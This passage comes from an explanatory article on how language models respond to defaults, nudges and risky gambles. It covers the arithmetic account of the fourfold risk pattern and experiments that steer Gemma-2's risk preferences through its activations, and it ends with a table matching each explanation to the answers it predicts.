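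The cause of this sensitivity is unclear. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, an earlier version of the study, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) suggested sycophancy as one factor. The later version distinguishes this sensitivity from sycophancy, because a default is part of the task and not a user's opinion. Models may treat anything prominent in a prompt as an instruction, or use it as a shortcut when they haven't worked out the answer.

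The results for reasoning give the shortcut explanation some support. GPT-5 accepted the default 99% of the time with minimal reasoning, but with medium reasoning it accepted the default less often than people did. In that task, low reasoning effort cost nearly 30 times as much as minimal effort, and medium effort more than 100 times as much. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a partial exception. When the game highlighted a row of prizes that was not the most valuable, the model was more likely to start with that row with medium reasoning than with low. Following the highlight was partly reasonable, though, because the game deducted 1 point instead of 3 for uncovering a highlighted prize.

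A project at the MIT Media Lab found similar behaviour in more realistic conditions. Across more than 80,000 experiments on a shopping website, product order, prices, ratings and added nudges influenced the choices of 17 agents much more than those of people. Prices and ratings are good reasons to prefer a product, so only part of that influence is a flaw.

### Arithmetic that looks like an attitude to risk

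People often show a "fourfold pattern" in choices between gambles. They avoid risk when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely, and take risks when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely. Prospect theory attributes this to the way people value outcomes and weight probabilities. The economist Ryan Oprea suggested that much of it comes from the difficulty of working out what a gamble is worth, and designed a version of the task that contains no risk. Instead of a 10% chance of $100, for example, the chooser might get the average of the amounts in 100 boxes, ten of which hold $100 and the rest nothing. That average is always $10, so anyone who values it at $15 has miscalculated.

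Zheng repeated the experiment on models. GPT-4o showed the fourfold pattern in both versions, with similar valuations, and still showed it when prompted to reason step by step. The reasoning model o1 gave values close to the correct ones in both versions. GPT-4o's apparent attitude to risk may therefore come from rough estimates of a weighted sum. This could also help explain why reasoning models tend to follow expected value (see "Reasoning training and the way a choice is presented").

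The account does not easily explain one result. When *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* also asked GPT-4o to think step by step, the model's prices almost equalled the expected values. The model can apparently do the calculation in one format but not in another, and neither study explains why.

### Changing a choice from inside the model

All these experiments change the text a model reads or is trained on. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) instead changed a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Google.

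First they measured its preferences through a chain of 3,000 choices. Every gamble had three possible prizes, $0, $50 and $100, and only the probabilities varied. The model chose between two gambles, and the one it chose then faced a new, randomly generated gamble. The method assumes that a new gamble z′ replaces the current gamble z with probability

π(z′) / [π(z) + π(z′)],

where π measures how strongly the model prefers a gamble. In the long run, the chain then holds each gamble in proportion to π. If the model picks one gamble over another three times out of four, π is three times as large for the first, and the chain holds it three times as often.

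Zhu and colleagues then asked the model how appealing each gamble was and recorded its activations. A regression found the combination of activations that best predicted π. They used the regression's coefficients as a "steering vector" v and added a multiple of it to the activations h while the model processed a new prompt:

h′ = h + c × v.

A positive coefficient c on the vector made the model choose the risky option more often, and a negative one made it more cautious. The tests used four choices, such as one between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. The vector also changed the model's ratings of 150 risky activities, including bungee jumping and cheating in exams.

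The intervention shows that changing activations along this direction can change the model's choices. That is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it doesn't show that the model normally uses this direction to make decisions. Suppose the model's score for the risky option minus its score for the safe one is roughly w · h, for some weights w. Adding c × v to h changes that difference by c × (w · v), so any vector v that isn't at right angles to w will change the choice if c is large enough.

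Controls can narrow down the explanations. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) steered models' tendency to defer to a wrong source. When a random vector of the same length replaced the steering vector, the results stayed within 1 to 2 percentage points of those without steering. Shuffling the labels in the data before computing the vector also removed the effect. Zhu and colleagues compared their method with a vector based on the difference between words such as "danger" and "safety". That vector had little influence on choices, so not every plausible vector works. A separate test is to remove the direction. If the model's ordinary choices stay the same, the model wasn't relying on it.

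It is also unclear whether the vector represents risk. The regression predicted the model's preference for a gamble, which presumably depends on the gamble's average payoff as well as its risk. A vector that represents a gamble's overall attractiveness could make the model accept more gambles without changing how it responds to risk.

The evidence doesn't point to a single preference stored in one place, either. The vector worked best on choices at layer 39 and on risk ratings at layer 8. Zhu and colleagues also computed a second vector from the prices the model put on the same gambles, and its correlation with the first was 0.64 at layer 41 but −0.63 at layer 1. Steering towards caution with the price-based vector once made the model describe riding a motorcycle as "absolutely amazing". The model's map of preferred gambles didn't resemble what expected utility theory or prospect theory predicts,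 so successful steering doesn't mean that either theory describes what the model computes.

### Which explanation predicts which kind of answer

| Explanation | Answers it predicts | What should change them |
|---|---|---|
| A learned script | Human-like, even on new stories | Removing or changing the study's name |
| A persona read as an instruction | Human-like, neutral or reversed, depending on the words | Describing the same character in different words |
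| Associations and prominent cues | Erratic, moving with details that should not matter | Replacing the cue with a neutral one |
| Rough arithmetic | Human-like, even when there is no risk | More reasoning, or a stated expected value |
| Completed arithmetic | Calculated | Making the options equal in value |

The table omits internal representations because they don't compete with the other explanations. A script, a persona or a cheerful picture can change a model's answer only by changing its activations. Steering can help locate that change, but it doesn't predict which kind of answer the model will give.

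Two of the explanations, a script and rough arithmetic, predict human-like answers. A script is the better explanation if the pattern depends on the study's name, while rough arithmetic is the better explanation if the pattern persists in a riskless version of the task.

A model that calculates expected values can still give erratic answers. When the options have equal expected value, as in the Asian disease problem, arithmetic doesn't settle the choice, and a name, a persona or a picture may be enough to decide it. If so, such cues should matter less as the difference in expected value grows. Zheng's data fit this loosely, since the pictures mattered most when the model's stated probability was neither very high nor very low. A direct test would keep the cue the same and raise the value of one option in small steps.
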